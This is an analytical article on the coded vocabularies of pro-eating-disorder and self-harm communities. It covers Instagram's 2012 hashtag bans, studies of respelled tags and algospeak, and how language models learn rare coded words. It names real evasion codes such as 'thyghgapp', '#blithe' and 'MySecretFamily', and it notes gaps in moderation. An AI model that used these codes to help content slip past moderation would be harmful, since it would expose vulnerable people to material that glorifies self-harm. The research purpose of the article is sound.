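# Language models and the coded vocabularies of pro-eating-disorder and self-harm communities

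## What are these coded vocabularies, and why do people use them?

Some people with eating disorders, and some who injure themselves, meet others who share their experience in online groups. Many of these groups have a coded vocabulary of words, spellings, emoji or images whose meaning is clear to members but at least partly hidden from outsiders or a platform's moderation systems.

A pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED) community is an online group that presents disordered eating as a choice that deserves support. Communities focused on anorexia are called "pro-ana". According to *‘You Are Not Alone, We’ve Got You’*, a 2024 study, pro-ED websites usually include message boards, blogs, dieting advice and galleries of thinspiration, or admired images that encourage extreme thinness. Meanspo, short for "mean inspiration", uses insults for the same purpose, and some members ask others to insult them.

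Self-harm communities form around what clinicians call non-suicidal self-injury, deliberately injuring one's own body without intending to die. Members write about urges and relapses, ask how to look after a wound, make bleak jokes, or look for someone to talk to. These communities overlap with eating-disorder communities. Chu, Karnati and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Eating Disorders Online Communities with Large Language Models*, mapped which hashtags appeared together in tweets about dieting and eating disorders, and found the tags of both subcultures in one tight cluster. Self-harm and eating disorders are still different conditions, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

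### Why people join, and what they find

Osler and Krueger (2021), in *ProAna Worlds*, argue that people stay on pro-ana sites because they find company there and feel understood. Journalists and doctors have often treated the sites as instruction manuals, but a person who came for instructions would leave after reading them. Members also share beliefs that are hard to challenge from outside, because when a parent or doctor urges a member to eat, the group takes it as proof that outsiders don't understand. Osler and Krueger are philosophers interpreting published interviews and posts, and they did not measure any of this, but their account fits what young people report. Khatwa, Rees and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content*, pooled 13 interview-based and similar studies of people aged 11 to 25 who had had an eating disorder or disordered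 eating. Participants went online to compare themselves with others and to find people like themselves, often when they had little support offline. Nearly all of them were female, so the review provides little evidence about boys.

The motives in self-harm communities look similar. In interviews for *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere*, adolescents who had posted pictures of their injuries on Instagram gave social reasons far more often than private ones. Megan Moreno, a clinician who has studied self-harm hashtags, told SBS that many of her patients feel alone and ashamed when they start, and that finding such a community can be "a huge lightening of your load".

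The harm often comes through the same friendships. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, describes members who look for a "buddy" to support them through anorexia by helping them lose more weight. Young women interviewed for *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm* had seen support groups make self-injury look normal or even admirable, and some had felt they were competing. Chu and colleagues describe a loop in which people easily find harmful posts, stay because the group is warm, and then see more harmful posts.

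Posting about self-harm or suicide seems to help some people and harm others, and it is hard to predict which it will do for any one person. The Australian survey *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content* included 145 respondents who had posted such content. Of these, 33.8% said posting helped them and 22.1% said it was harmful; 32.4% reported that it stopped them from self-harming, while 26.2% reported that it increased their desire to. The group is small, and people can misjudge how posting affected them.

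Many sites carry both encouragement to recover and encouragement to continue, and Gerrard doubts that "pro-ED" is always the right label for them. A code word is decent evidence that the writer knows the community, but much weaker evidence of what the writer wants.

### The kinds of code

The simplest code is an altered spelling. Instagram users turned "thighgap" into "thyghgapp" after the platform restricted the ordinary spelling. Researchers call the moderated hashtag the root tag and call an altered spelling with the same meaning a lexical variant. Members also use abbreviations, such as "thinspo" for thinspiration and "SH" for self-harm. "Ana" began as short for anorexia, but members came to treat Ana as a person, a protector to whom they write letters and prayers.

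A euphemism replaces the original word entirely. The review *Social Media Use and Mental Health* reports that in 2014 a search for "MySecretFamily", an Instagram hashtag for a community built around self-injury and mental illness, gave about 900,000 results. Emoji can work in a similar way. Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo (2025), in *Digital mental health and hidden support*, found emoji in the titles of 19.3% of 400 TikTok posts about self-harm, most often hearts and other signs of affection. Because hearts are so common, any special meaning must come from the picture and words around them. Images can also serve as code without any text. Gerrard learned to recognise pro-ED posts partly by a bleached, black-and-white style borrowed from art and fashion photography.

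Some of these codes are harder for outsiders to understand than others. Anyone can sound out "thyghgapp", but "MySecretFamily" has to be explained because nothing in it points to injury. Sukhija, Mancinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*, could not work out some of the slang in two Reddit self-harm groups until they found a post where a member had defined it. Pictures are harder still, because software that reads only text cannot process them. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) adds that the meanings of images and sounds in pro-ED videos change quickly, so a guide to them soon goes out of date.

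### Three purposes

The obvious purpose of these vocabularies is to get past moderation. Wording that people understand but automated moderation fails to detect is now widely called algospeak. The best evidence that restrictions produce it comes from comparing Instagram, which restricted pro-ED hashtags in 2012, with Twitter, which did not. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) found a hashtag variant in 51.9% of the pro-ED Instagram posts it examined and in 15.0% of the tweets. The count is generous, since it includes forms such as "eatingdisorders", which looks more like a plural than a disguise. But nearly all the variants on Twitter were a single character away from the original, and more elaborate ones were common only on Instagram.

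People also use codes to show that they belong. In the Instagram data, newcomers used the most altered spellings and moved back towards standard ones the longer they stayed. If the spellings were only a way around a filter, long-standing members would have had as much reason to keep them. Stewart and colleagues suggest three explanations that their data can't distinguish: newcomers may be proving themselves, they may be claiming a hashtag of their own, or some may be banned members who have returned under new names and are trying not to lose another account. The third explanation would make the pattern evidence of evasion.

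The Reddit study of self-harm slang gives somewhat better support to membership as an explanation. Sukhija and colleagues sorted 410 posts, each with its comments, by main theme. Belonging was the most common theme, with 103 posts, just ahead of medical care with 102. The posts came from two groups, one with strict moderators and one with lenient moderators, yet the five slang words they tracked were about equally common in both samples. We would expect a difference if the slang were mainly a defence against moderators. This similarity is weak evidence, though, because the team selected every post for containing slang.

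The third purpose is to avoid stigma and keep family from noticing. Gerrard discusses profile descriptions that other members recognise but parents overlook. Some users add a disclaimer such as "not pro-anything", which may reassure a moderator or may be a sincere attempt to reject a label they dislike. A euphemism can also soften the subject for the person using it. In two of the Reddit posts, users objected to the slang for roughly that reason, saying it gave something serious a cute name.

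A single word can serve all these purposes at once. Martínez-Pastor and colleagues think the self-harm euphemisms on TikTok may both help users avoid detection and signal membership. So if a platform lifted its restrictions, strange spellings would probably become less common, but I would not expect the private vocabulary to disappear.

### What a platform can do

Content moderation covers a platform's rules and actions on what users may post, find or be shown. It usually starts with search. Gerrard found that Instagram handled pro-ED searches in four ways: it returned nothing, showed only a few dozen top posts, displayed a "no posts yet" message, or put a content advisory (a warning or an offer of help) in front of the results, which remained available. According to *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (2024), TikTok redirects pro-anorexia searches to mental health resources.

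Platforms also remove posts and accounts. When a user flags a post, software compares it with known banned material, and a human moderator may then have a few seconds to decide. A platform can also stop recommending material it does not remove. After Gerrard browsed eating-disorder boards on Pinterest, the company emailed her "Hip bones, Workout music and other topics you might love". A member who receives posts this way does not need to search, so never sees the advisory.

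Software has to identify a post before it can act on it. A word list does this by matching text against listed terms. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it can use the whole caption. The classifier's task is detection, which means deciding whether a post belongs to a harmful category. It can flag the right post without decoding, the separate task of stating what a coded expression means.

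Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of harmful items it finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. If a batch contains 100 harmful posts and a word list flags 80 posts, 40 of them correctly, its recall is 40% and its precision is 50%.

New spellings reduce the recall of keyword lists. A list that contains "thighgap" misses "thyghgapp" until someone adds it, and by then there may be another. In Moreno's 2014 study of ambiguous self-harm hashtags, only a third of the relevant tags brought up an advisory. A looser pattern can catch many spellings at once, but one loose enough for every version of "ana" also catches unrelated words, and Ana is a common first name. The study that compiled the Instagram variants used patterns of this kind, and the matches then had to be checked by hand.

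Filters that look for coded terms also catch innocent uses of the same words. A Tumblr official told BuzzFeed News, in *Inside The Secret World Of Teen Suicide Hashtags*, that a first name used as code for suicide "can mean so many other things". Even plain terms are unreliable. Across the studies in the review *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, between about 9% and 66% of posts under self-harm or suicide hashtags contained such content. The lowest figure counts only explicit pictures of self-harm, so it understates how much relevant content the hashtags contain, but even at 66%, a platform that removed every post under a tag would be wrong about a third of the time.

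### How a language model learns a rare word

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict and produce text from large amounts of existing text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, most of that text comes from the web. The model assigns probabilities to the next fragment of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment a little more likely. The model learns what words mean from how they are used. If "thinspo" keeps appearing where "thinspiration" would also fit, the adjustments push the model towards treating the two alike. A rare word leads to few such adjustments, so the model learns its meaning less reliably. A more common meaning of the same word can also outweigh the coded one. For example, "Ana" in web text usually refers to a person rather than to anorexia. An altered spelling may reach the model as a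 string of unusual fragments, which it can connect to the original word only through the surrounding words or similar misspellings in its training text.

Those numbers stop changing once training ends, so they don't capture a word that a community coins the following month, or a new meaning for an old word, although the model may still infer something from the rest of the sentence. The same limit applies to a persona chatbot, a language model that a user or company has given a character with its own manner and background. To get past the limit, someone has to supply newer text, either alongside the question (a glossary or search results, say) or through further training. Chu and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an openly available model, on posts from separate Twitter communities, partly because clinicians may not know a community's language and members are hard to recruit as annotators.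 The tweets it generated in the voice of the eating-disorder community promoted and glorified harmful behaviour, so the model had picked up more than vocabulary.

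## What happened when Instagram restricted pro-eating-disorder hashtags?

In April 2012 Instagram changed its Community Guidelines to forbid accounts, images and hashtags that promoted self-harm, in which it included eating disorders. The Next Web's *Instagram restricts ‘thinspiration’ hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012) reported that searches for "thinspiration", "probulimia" and "proanorexia" stopped working immediately. Instagram also threatened to disable, without warning, any account that urged people towards an eating disorder. GMA Network's *Instagram cracks down on suicidal, self-harm posts* reported that the company asked users to flag such photos and accounts.

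Under the policy, Holt explained in the Daily Dot, people could still post about their own experience as long as the focus was on recovery or open discussion. A block on a search term can't apply that rule, because the rule depends on the purpose of each post. Blocking "thinspiration" hides a post by someone who wants others to join them in losing weight, but also one under the same tag by someone describing how they stopped.

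Instagram planned a milder treatment for tags that people used to discuss these subjects without necessarily promoting them. Those tags would stay searchable, but behind a content advisory with links to sources of help. The Next Web reported that the advisories would come in "a future update", so they began later than the stricter treatment. Any before-and-after comparison that uses April 2012 as the dividing line for advisory tags therefore includes some time without advisories in the "after" period.

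### From 8 million posts to 672 spellings

The main evidence on what pro-ED users did next comes from *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016), the first large quantitative study of these communities after the restrictions. The team collected 8 million public posts through Instagram's programming interface, which let outside software request posts by hashtag. They then kept only the posts under moderated tags or respellings of them, about 2.5 million from 2011 to 2014.

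The researchers started with 17 root tags, some of which Instagram had banned from search and others it had put behind an advisory. They found 672 lexical variants, an average of about 40 per root. They call a root and its variants a chain.

"Thyghgapp" counts as a variant because it meets the criteria for both spelling and meaning. "MySecretFamily" would not meet the spelling criterion, and the ordinary word "and" would not meet the meaning criterion, though it is only one letter away from "ana".

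These rules and the manual checks make the count of variants trustworthy, but the count would miss a member who replaced "thinspiration" with an unrelated word. The study can therefore show people moving to new spellings, but it would record a move to a new euphemism as a fall in activity.

### Measuring how far a spelling has moved

Chancellor and colleagues measured the variants by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character additions, removals or replacements needed to turn one word into another.

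The edit distance between "thighgap" and "thyghgapp" is 2, because turning the first into the second takes at least two changes (replacing the "i" with a "y" and adding a "p" at the end). The title of the later paper by Stewart and colleagues includes "anarexia", which is one change from "anorexia", and "anarexyia", which is two.

The variants moved further from their roots over the years of the study. This finding underlies the common description of an arms race, in which each new restriction pushes the community into a stranger spelling, but the evidence for a steady race is thin. When the team fitted straight lines to edit distance over time, the lines had an R² between .20 and .34, meaning that they accounted for only 20% to 34% of the variation in edit distance.

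The trend could be real despite the low R², since a noisy series can still rise. Stewart and colleagues' study of over two million Instagram posts, which shares two authors with this one, also found that spelling variation became more frequent. But a straight line fitted to several years of data cannot show whether anything changed in April 2012 in particular, or why the spellings drifted.

At least two things other than evading moderators could explain the drift towards odder spellings. Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers used the most altered spellings, so a community that was gaining members quickly would drift this way even if no individual changed their habits. Users may also have wanted tags of their own. The most readable one-letter changes get used first, so someone who wants a fresh tag later has to go further from the original. Moderation probably contributed as well, since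 elaborate variants were much rarer on Twitter, which had no such restrictions.

### What happened to posting

The study's results on activity point in several directions.

| What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Use of banned tags, before and after the policy | Fell by 52% on average |
| Use of advisory tags, before and after the policy | Rose by 22% on average |
| Number of posts under variants and under their roots | 70% fewer under variants on average, but variants outgrew the root in four chains |
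| Likes on variant posts and on root posts | About 30% more on variant posts |
| Comments on variant posts and on root posts | About 15% more on variant posts |

Chancellor and colleagues concluded from this that moderation had been mostly ineffective, and in their abstract they describe the pro-ED communities as "active and thriving". The table does not obviously support this, since the biggest change it shows is that people used the banned tags about half as much.

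By a rough calculation, the variant spellings replaced only part of the lost posts. Suppose a banned tag had 100 posts a month before the policy and 48 after it, a fall of 52%. If all its variants together draw 70% fewer posts than the tag does now, they add about 14, for a total of 62. If the 70% is instead measured from the tag's original 100 posts, the variants add 30, for a total of 78.

This calculation relies on averages, and a few very large chains could differ from the typical one. The 70% covers chains with advisory roots as well as chains with banned roots. The calculation also leaves out anyone who moved to a word that no spelling pattern would catch. Still, a reader could use the same figures to argue that the bans half worked.

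The paper's introduction and results section give different accounts of what rose by 22%, so the figure is weak evidence. Even if it describes the advisory tags, it doesn't show that advisories attract people, or that bans reduce posting and advisories do not, because Instagram did not assign tags to the two treatments at random. It banned words that openly promoted eating disorders and put advisories on more general ones, such as names of illnesses, that people in recovery and people with no connection to pro-ED groups would also use. These general words may well have become more common on Instagram for reasons unrelated to the advisories.

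### The missing posts

Instagram's programming interface returned no posts for banned tags, so the team could collect a post with a banned root tag only if it also carried another tag they had searched for.

Suppose 1,000 posts carried a banned tag, and 600 of them had no other tag on the team's list. The dataset would contain only the other 400. If variants of that tag appeared on 500 posts, and the interface returned all of them, the variants would seem more common than the banned tag, by 500 posts to 400, although the banned tag appeared on twice as many posts.

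This matters most for the four chains in which variants outgrew their roots, the study's most striking evidence that bans backfire. All four had banned roots. Variants did not outgrow the root in any chain with an advisory root, where the interface returned root posts as usual. The authors' explanation may still be right, because a ban gives people much more reason to leave the root than an advisory does. But undercounting root posts would produce the same pattern, and the data cannot show how much each contributed.

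The missing posts may also distort the 52% fall, though the direction is harder to guess. If the proportion of posts with a second, searchable tag stayed the same throughout, the "before" and "after" figures would be too low by the same proportion, and the percentage would hold. If people added more tags to each post after the ban so that others could still find it, the team would have caught a larger share of the later posts, and the true fall would be greater than 52%. If people used fewer tags, the true fall would be smaller.

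Deleted posts are a further problem. The interface was already returning nothing for banned tags when the team collected its data, so the team must have collected the pre-policy posts after the policy took effect. Older posts from any account that Instagram disabled in 2012 would have been missing by then. Those losses would make activity before the policy look lower than it was, and the fall afterwards look smaller.

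### No comparison group

The study has no control group of similar tags that Instagram left alone, so nobody can say what would have happened to the 17 roots without the policy.

That matters more because Instagram's users, owner and public attention were all changing at about the same time as its rules. According to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*, Instagram grew from 1 million users to 15 million during 2011. The new guidelines came eleven days after Facebook announced that it was buying the company, and a month after the Huffington Post warned that Instagram's pro-anorexia community might be the next to draw criticism.

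Some of the results look better for Instagram once user growth is taken into account. If the number of users tripled while posts under advisory tags rose by 22%, for example, the number of those posts per user would have fallen by about 59%. Any substantial growth would have a similar effect, and a halving in the use of banned tags would be an even larger drop per user.

A company under press pressure is likely to ban the tags that journalists have just written about, and use of those tags may be at a temporary peak. Some of them would have declined anyway as the attention passed or tagging fashions changed, so part of the 52% decline could have happened without the ban.

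Twitter is the closest thing to a comparison group, but the comparison covers only how people spelled their tags, so we can't tell from it whether the policy increased or reduced pro-ED posting on Instagram.

### Likes, comments and self-harm tags

Chancellor and colleagues interpret the extra likes and comments on variant posts as a sign of a closer community whose members give each other more support for disordered eating. This is plausible, because someone who knows to search for "thyghgapp" is probably more committed than someone who types "thighgap", and committed members may respond to each other more.

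The ban could also have caused the difference directly, because users could search for posts under a searchable variant but not under a banned root. Fewer people would then see root posts, so fewer would like them. If so, the 30% gap partly reflects the search block working as intended. Variants also became more common as Instagram grew, so the average variant post probably had a larger potential audience than the average root post. A fair comparison would match posts by date, number of tags and the poster's follower count.

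More worryingly, the team found that posts tagged with the variants often also carried tags about self-harm or tags expressing distress and vulnerability. *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's press release about the study, adds that posts under the variants discussed isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community.

This could have happened in two ways. The restrictions may have put off people with a passing interest, so that those who carried on under new spellings were the ones who had already been most unwell. In that case the ban sorted people without making anyone worse. Alternatively, the ban may have harmed the people who moved to the variants by cutting them off from recovery posts and less severely ill members, and surrounding them with others in serious distress.

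Following the same users before and after April 2012 would help separate these. If a typical user's posts turned darker after the user moved to a variant, and did so more than the posts of similar users who stayed with the root, that would be evidence of harm. Comparing two sets of posts can't provide that evidence, but it does suggest that people who use a variant are, on average, in more trouble than people who use the ordinary word, which is useful to anyone deciding where to offer help. The finding concerns tags on eating-disorder posts, and nobody checked whether the people who wrote them were injuring themselves.

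### The same question for self-harm

In *Secret Society 123*, Moreno, Ton and colleagues (2016) studied self-harm hashtags on Instagram by having people closely examine a much smaller sample. They found the kind of code that the spelling patterns could not detect.

The researchers started from one tag, "#selfharmmm". Moreno told KNKX, a public radio station in Washington state, that Instagram had blocked the ordinary term, so users added an "m". When Instagram blocked that as well, users added another. This is the clearest description of a chain of spellings growing in direct response to moderation, but it is a researcher's summary in an interview and includes no dates or counts.

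The team searched for the tag over 12 days in June 2014 and examined 201 posts from 193 usernames. (The review *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* gives 225 posts.) They listed the other hashtags on each post and assessed the meaning of the likely candidates in a structured way, partly by checking whether people also used each tag consistently for self-harm on other platforms. According to the review, this was the only one of the ten studies it covers that went beyond agreement between coders to confirm what the tags meant.

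The process identified ten self-harm hashtags that varied widely in how ambiguous they were. The meaning of "#selfinjuryy" is obvious. "#Cat" is an everyday word that looks like "cut". "#Blithe" gives no hint of self-harm, and some users also wrote it backwards as "#ehtilb".

That last pair shows that edit distance is a poor measure of secrecy. Turning "blithe" into "ehtilb" takes six changes, the most that any two six-letter words can need, yet a reader who thinks of reading it backwards will recognize it immediately. "Cat" is only one change from "cut" but disguises it far better, because millions of people use the word "cat" innocently. The growing edit distances in the pro-ED data therefore show only that the spellings were becoming less like the originals, not that the codes were becoming harder to understand.

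Moreno and colleagues also recorded the number of search results for each tag at two points in time. Results for "#MySecretFamily" rose from about 900,000 to more than 1.5 million. Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, give the interval as 150 days, which works out to 4,000 or more additional posts a day. The other tags also grew substantially.

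A hashtag's total post count rises whenever people add posts faster than they disappear, so a rising total does not by itself mean that a community is becoming more active. Instagram as a whole was also growing. "#MySecretFamily" covered a range of mental health problems, including self-harm, so its total is not a count of self-harm posts. It does show that a very large group was using a coded name in the open two years after the policy.

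People kept using ordinary words alongside the codes, as making a tag hard to search for does not stop people from typing it. University of Georgia's *Adolescents use social media to post about self-injury* describes a later study that counted more than 1.2 million Instagram posts with one of five popular self-injury hashtags, including "#cutting", and found that use of "#selfharm" rose during the study.

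### How often did the advisory appear?

In *Secret Society 123*, a third of the relevant self-harm tags brought up an advisory (6 out of 18, according to Marchant and colleagues).

With only 18 tags, two more advisories would have raised the percentage to 44%. The tags also all came from posts that already carried a spelling people had invented to avoid moderation, so we would expect Instagram to do worse on them than on self-harm tags in general. Still, 12 of the tags produced no advisory, and the team had found them using only a public search. Moreno told KNKX that anyone with an internet connection and a mouse could have done the same study.

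Instagram may have left some of the gaps deliberately. Everyone looking for pictures of cats would see an advisory on "#cat", and a company might reasonably decide against that. That reason doesn't apply to "#selfinjuryy", which has no innocent use. According to the abstract, the advisories "were not reliable", and parents and healthcare providers remain the main people to raise the subject with teenagers.

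This also changes how to read the rise in pro-ED advisory tags. If advisories were missing from most self-harm tags that should have had them, coverage of eating-disorder variants may have been just as patchy, though Moreno and colleagues did not check those. In that case, someone who saw an advisory on a root tag could have tried a respelling and seen none. Neither team measured whether people who saw an advisory turned back, followed the link to help or clicked through, so the studies show that Instagram applied advisories inconsistently but provide very little evidence about whether they work.

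### Was the moderation ineffective?

That depends on what Instagram's restrictions were meant to achieve, and the two studies are informative about only some of the possible aims.

If the restrictions were meant to remove these communities from Instagram, they failed. By 2014, hundreds of respellings were in use, people were liking and commenting on the posts, and a self-harm community with a coded name had well over a million posts. Chancellor and colleagues have strong evidence for this, and their method probably underestimates how much pro-ED activity continued, since it could not track anyone who switched to a pro-ED equivalent of "#blithe".

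The restrictions may have helped with a more modest aim, which was to keep people from finding the material by accident or out of curiosity. A teenager who heard the word "thinspiration" at school and typed it into Instagram got no results, and would have needed to know a variant or see one on a neighbouring post to get further. The fall in banned tags and the smaller size of most variant communities are consistent with a reduced audience. But this evidence is indirect, because posts, likes and comments come from people who take part, and most people who look at this material probably leave no trace that outside researchers can count. Instagram's own records of searches and views would have shown whether the audience shrank.

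Neither study measured whether the bans reduced illness and injury, which is the aim that matters most. Georgia Tech claimed in the headline of its press release that banning words "makes it worse", but this goes well beyond the data, because it would require knowing what would have happened without the bans. The study supports, at most, the conclusions that bans moved some people to new spellings, that the posts there contained more signs of distress, and that the bans might have contributed to that distress.

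"Mostly ineffective" is therefore too strong as a general verdict, though it fairly describes word lists used to shut a community down. The team's proposal to leave the tags searchable and put help on the results page may be a better idea, but they did not test it. Stricter rules also have drawbacks. Marchant (2026) studied how people with a history of self-harm experienced the platforms' 2019 restrictions, and warns that untested blanket measures can have unintended consequences.

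The lack of testing is a long-standing problem. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, published in 2020, eight years after the policy, found no formal test of making self-harm hashtags unusable. Only Instagram could run a good test, and the design would be simple. It could list the tags it intended to restrict, restrict a random half first, and compare the two halves for a few months before restricting the rest. Counting searches and views as well as posts would show how many people the restriction turned away and how many switched to another term.

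## How did the codes change after the hashtag bans?

Instead of respelling banned hashtags, some pro-ED users got around the bans by using no hashtags at all. Research that collects posts by hashtag misses untagged posts like these. Gerrard looked for them on Instagram and Tumblr a few years after the bans.

She opened new accounts on both platforms. Instagram had restricted searches for hashtags but, at the time, not searches for people, so she looked for accounts that mentioned the subject in their names or profile texts. She found 96, of which 74 were public. Tumblr let users follow a topic as they would follow a blog, and its recommendations led her to 50 more accounts. She coded 2,612 posts by hand. Only 779 had a hashtag (35% of the Instagram posts and 22% of the Tumblr posts), so anyone who collected these accounts' posts by tag would have missed about 70% of them.

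The share of untagged posts in pro-ED communities as a whole may be lower than Gerrard found. Her method on Instagram could only find people who had announced the subject in their profiles, and they have less need to repeat it under every picture. She also had no count from before 2012 and none for ordinary users, who may not tag much either. So we can't tell from her numbers whether the bans made people give up tags, although she thinks awareness of moderation is a likely reason. On Instagram, users had often just moved plain terms such as "thinspo" from the caption to the profile, where her searches found them.

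### What marks a post without a tag

Many profiles listed the owner's past, present and target weights in abbreviations. Fitness accounts use the same abbreviations, so a moderator would have to look at the numbers and know which ones are dangerous. Other users invited followers to join games built around not eating. Some mentioned a back-up account in case the platform closed the main one, the clearest sign in Gerrard's material that users had moderators in mind.

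A glossary wouldn't help much with most of this. The abbreviations and the black-and-white photography are common knowledge, but Gerrard learned to recognise the combination only after reading posts for a long time, and she accepts that she may have misread some of them.

The same problem is harder to solve with pictures. Pinterest's guidelines gave an example of an acceptable image, a slim body with text about fitness and meals printed across it. In a companion essay, *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, Gerrard asks what would happen if someone removed the text and left only the body, perhaps in black and white. The picture could then pass as thinspiration, although the body would be the same. A moderator would need the caption, the profile and probably the account's other posts to judge it, which is one reason researchers have begun to build datasets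 that combine image, sound and text.

Platforms had a practical reason to rely on tags in 2012, because users tagged pictures to say what they were about and software was poor at working that out. Gerrard gives the example of the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose automatic tagger labelled pictures of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym" in 2015. Software recognises objects far better now, but recognising a thin body still doesn't show why someone posted the picture.

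### Finding material without a code word

Code words help members find each other, but recommendation systems can connect them without code words. Gerrard didn't post, like anything or follow any users during her research, yet all three platforms she studied began to show her pro-ED material. After she privately saved some posts on Instagram, the app suggested similar ones. When she followed the topic "bulimia" on Tumblr, the site displayed an offer of help and, directly below it, the message "All the best things about bulimia will automatically show up on your dashboard". Pinterest suggested searches about suicide beside an eating-disorder image, linking the two subjects without any user having tagged them together.

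Young people with eating disorders describe much the same experience on TikTok. In interviews for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, they said that after they watched a single video, the app kept showing them more and they found it hard to make it stop. The researchers called this theme "View One, See More".

Gerrard concludes that tag restrictions mainly protect people who are curious and not yet involved, which fits the evidence from Instagram's 2012 bans.

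### Algospeak is meant for everyone

Changing words to get past moderation has since become common among people unconnected to eating disorders or self-harm. In June and July 2022, three researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators about the practice. They found the creators by collecting 70 substitute words and emoji from news articles and social media, then messaging 198 people who used them. The creators they interviewed mostly made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life, comedy and books, and none posted mainly about eating disorders or self-harm.

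A creator who writes "seggs" for "sex" wants every viewer to understand it at once and only the software to miss it, which limits how far the creator can alter the word. An Instagram user who wrote "#blithe" for self-harm wanted most people to miss the meaning too, because a community's code is meant for its members. Outsiders can therefore learn algospeak like "seggs" more easily than a community's code. The interviewers could compile their 70 terms largely from the press, but Moreno and colleagues had to check how people used each ambiguous self-harm tag before they could say what it meant.

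An algospeak word becomes more useful when millions of people learn it, at least until the platform starts detecting it, whereas a community's code loses much of its purpose once parents and teachers learn it. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, though. The list of 70 included the ordinary abbreviations for eating disorder and self-harm, which members of these communities use with each other and creators use when they talk to the public about recovery.

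The creators had worked out what TikTok restricted through trial and error, reading its guidelines and watching what others did. One believed that the company kept an unpublished list of forbidden words. Another was surprised that people disguised the word "abortion" and asked, "you really think that they're checking that?" Some had good reason for their suspicions. A creator of educational videos about sexual assault wrote the word "harassment" in one of them, and TikTok removed it as harassment. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies this language, calls it "linguistic self-censorship" and told Yates, an editor at the University of Illinois, that the moderation behind it most affects people who are already marginalised.

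Creators also believed that TikTok gradually learned their substitutes, which pushed them towards newer words, emoji and gestures. The researchers' own searches give this some support, as three of the 70 terms brought up no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis line. However, the interviews can't show how often TikTok penalised plain words, because they included only creators who already used algospeak, not those who had used the ordinary words for years without trouble.

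### Changing words on a suspicion

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026), a much larger study, comes closer to testing whether people change the right words. It examined 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots, from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

These videos suit the question because the narrator usually says a word in full while the caption disguises it. In a video about *The Hobbit*, the caption replaced the second character of the word for "elf" (*jing ling*) with the letter L. Zhao used software to read the captions from the video image, then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o pick out suspicious words and suggest the originals. Zhao checked the suggestions by hand and kept only those that could be confirmed, which left a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The dictionary covers only Chinese characters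 that creators replaced with Latin letters, so it excludes euphemisms, emoji and omitted words.

About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration. Zhao's totals for all topics add up to about 3.3 million uses of the words in the dictionary, and creators disguised fewer than 3% of them. They altered words about killing most often, 5.5% of the time. If these words reliably got a video suppressed, creators would probably disguise them far more consistently.

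The words for "first" and "most" are the oddest entries on the list. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin enforces this against sellers. A Douyin vice president has said that the restriction doesn't apply to ordinary users, and that many of the lists of supposedly forbidden words are rumours. Creators still disguised words like "first" and "most" more than 10,000 times in captions about films.

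Zhao also restored the original words in a sample of the captions and ran the captions through two commercial tools that creators use to check text before posting it. At least one tool flagged 61 (36%) of the 171 words that creators had altered. Most of the words the tools flagged were ones that creators had left unchanged.

This doesn't prove that the creators were wrong. The tools aren't Douyin's own filter, and their makers have a reason to exaggerate the danger, while Douyin has a reason to understate it. Because Zhao could not observe what the platform suppressed, the study is good evidence that creators act without knowing the rules but weaker evidence that they act needlessly.

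Creators disguised fewer words in videos that contained paid advertisements. Zhao had expected more, because these creators have more to lose if the platform suppresses the video. The alteration rate was 1.3 percentage points lower with an advertisement, and 3.1 points lower for the most frequently altered words. (In one sentence, Zhao calls the second figure an increase, but the coefficient is negative.) However, creators altered superlatives more often, changing 3.0% of them in videos with advertisements and 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. This is what we would expect if creators follow a published rule where one exists and guess elsewhere, but the evidence comes from only 498 videos with advertisements.

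The word for "suicide" was among the twenty that these creators altered most, but they were retelling films, so the altered word doesn't indicate the writer's own state of mind.

### An arms race with a lot of guessing

Instagram's tag bans partly fit the pattern of an arms race, in which each side responds to what the other has just done, because anyone could search for a tag and see that it returned nothing. But users can't see whether a platform has quietly shown a post to fewer people, so they may change a word after a drop in views whether the drop was a penalty or the video was just dull.

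A count of altered words therefore reflects what users fear as well as what platforms do. Users may have adopted some of the 672 respellings in the Instagram data because of rumours or because other people used them, not because they had run into a block themselves. Zhao found no sudden or steady change in alteration rates over the months with usable data, which also doesn't look like escalation, though most of the channels were new and the period was short.

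Some strangely spelled tags on TikTok posts about eating disorders may be innocent, though the platform might treat them as a sign that the writer has something to hide. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) found coded eating-disorder tags next to ordinary ones, and warned that vulnerable people who search for an ordinary term could come across harmful videos that way. But one of the tags they counted was a misspelling of a tag for recovery from anorexia. It appeared 61 times in their data, and 55 of those posts also carried the plain tag "#recovery".

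For *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places*, researchers used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of TikTok videos under tags that they had classed as attempts to evade moderation. Most of the summaries were about recovery and awareness. People who want to talk about getting better apparently disguise their tags too, perhaps because they expect TikTok to treat any mention of an eating disorder as a violation. Some of the tags may be typing errors, since one differs from the correct spelling by a single neighbouring key.

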